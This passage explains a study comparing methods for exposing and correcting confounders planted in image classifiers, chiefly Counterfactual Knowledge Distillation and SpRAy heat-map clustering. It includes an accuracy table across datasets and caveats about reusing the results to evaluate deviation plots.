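Each set except Follicles had two versions. In the symmetric version, the confounder matched the class in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the confounder was present in half the images of one class and almost always absent from the other. Each version had only 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare combination of class and confounder appeared in just eight training images and two validation images.

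Accuracy on validation images with the same bias was mostly high, but it fell when each combination of class and confounder counted equally. On symmetric Squares, it fell from 97.5% to 51.1%, about chance level, so that classifier had plainly learned the planted rule. On symmetric Blond, it fell only from 92.0% to 72.7%, so the classifier relied less on the confounder. Step 3 is needed because a model may not fully learn a planted rule.

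Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), one of the five correction methods, creates counterfactual images by altering each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A second classifier, trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert, then checks whether the true class has changed too. If a face still isn't smiling, the alteration must have changed something else, such as the watermark. CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the last layer.

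The table gives accuracy when all combinations count equally. The last column is for SpRAy, a separate method that tries to find confounders by grouping heat maps of important pixels.

| Images | Version | Before correction | After CFKD | Usable groups from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | Yes |
| Squares | Asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | Yes |
| Smiling | Symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | Yes, with many errors |
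| Smiling | Asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | No |
| Blond | Symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | No |
| Blond | Asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | No |
| Camelyon17 | Symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | No |
| Camelyon17 | Asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | Yes, with many errors |
| Follicles | Original | 72.5% | 83.9% | Yes, with some errors |

CFKD had the best result of the five methods in six of the nine cases, and its average rose from 64.7% to 84.1%. These numbers measure how well the counterfactual images helped repair a classifier, not how often they exposed the confounder. But CFKD adds only pictures whose true class stayed the same, so gains this large suggest that the search often changed the confounder.

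The result may not carry over to deviation plots. CFKD's search uses a generative model to keep the pictures realistic, unlike a plain search for the smallest change. The stand-in expert had learned from balanced data, which gave CFKD knowledge that the other four methods lacked, although they received the correct confounder labels instead. Bender helped invent both CFKD and its search method. The study covers only images, with one trained network for each version of the data.

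In the failure on asymmetric Camelyon17, the altered tissue samples looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender could not work out what was wrong with them. They would have needed expert knowledge to judge whether a change was meaningful. An analyst with a table of connections has an easier task, because a tag has either changed or not.

SpRAy did well when the planted rule was simple. On Squares, at least 82% of the images in every group it found belonged there. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. On other data, it found patterns that nobody had planted. Some Camelyon17 images, all in the same class, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the tint. With the Blond photographs, it often grouped people by the colour of the background.

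If the chart gives its longest bar to a feature other than a planted tag, the detector may have found an accidental pattern in the data that predicts the label as well as the tag does. Changing only that feature in fresh records will show whether the detector uses it.

Even the successes took a great deal of tuning and visual inspection by people who knew what they were looking for, and Delzer and Bender doubt that somebody without this knowledge could have reproduced them. This advantage is easy to remove when testing a deviation plot. One person plants the rule, and another, who has not been told what it is, chooses the search settings and writes down the reading.
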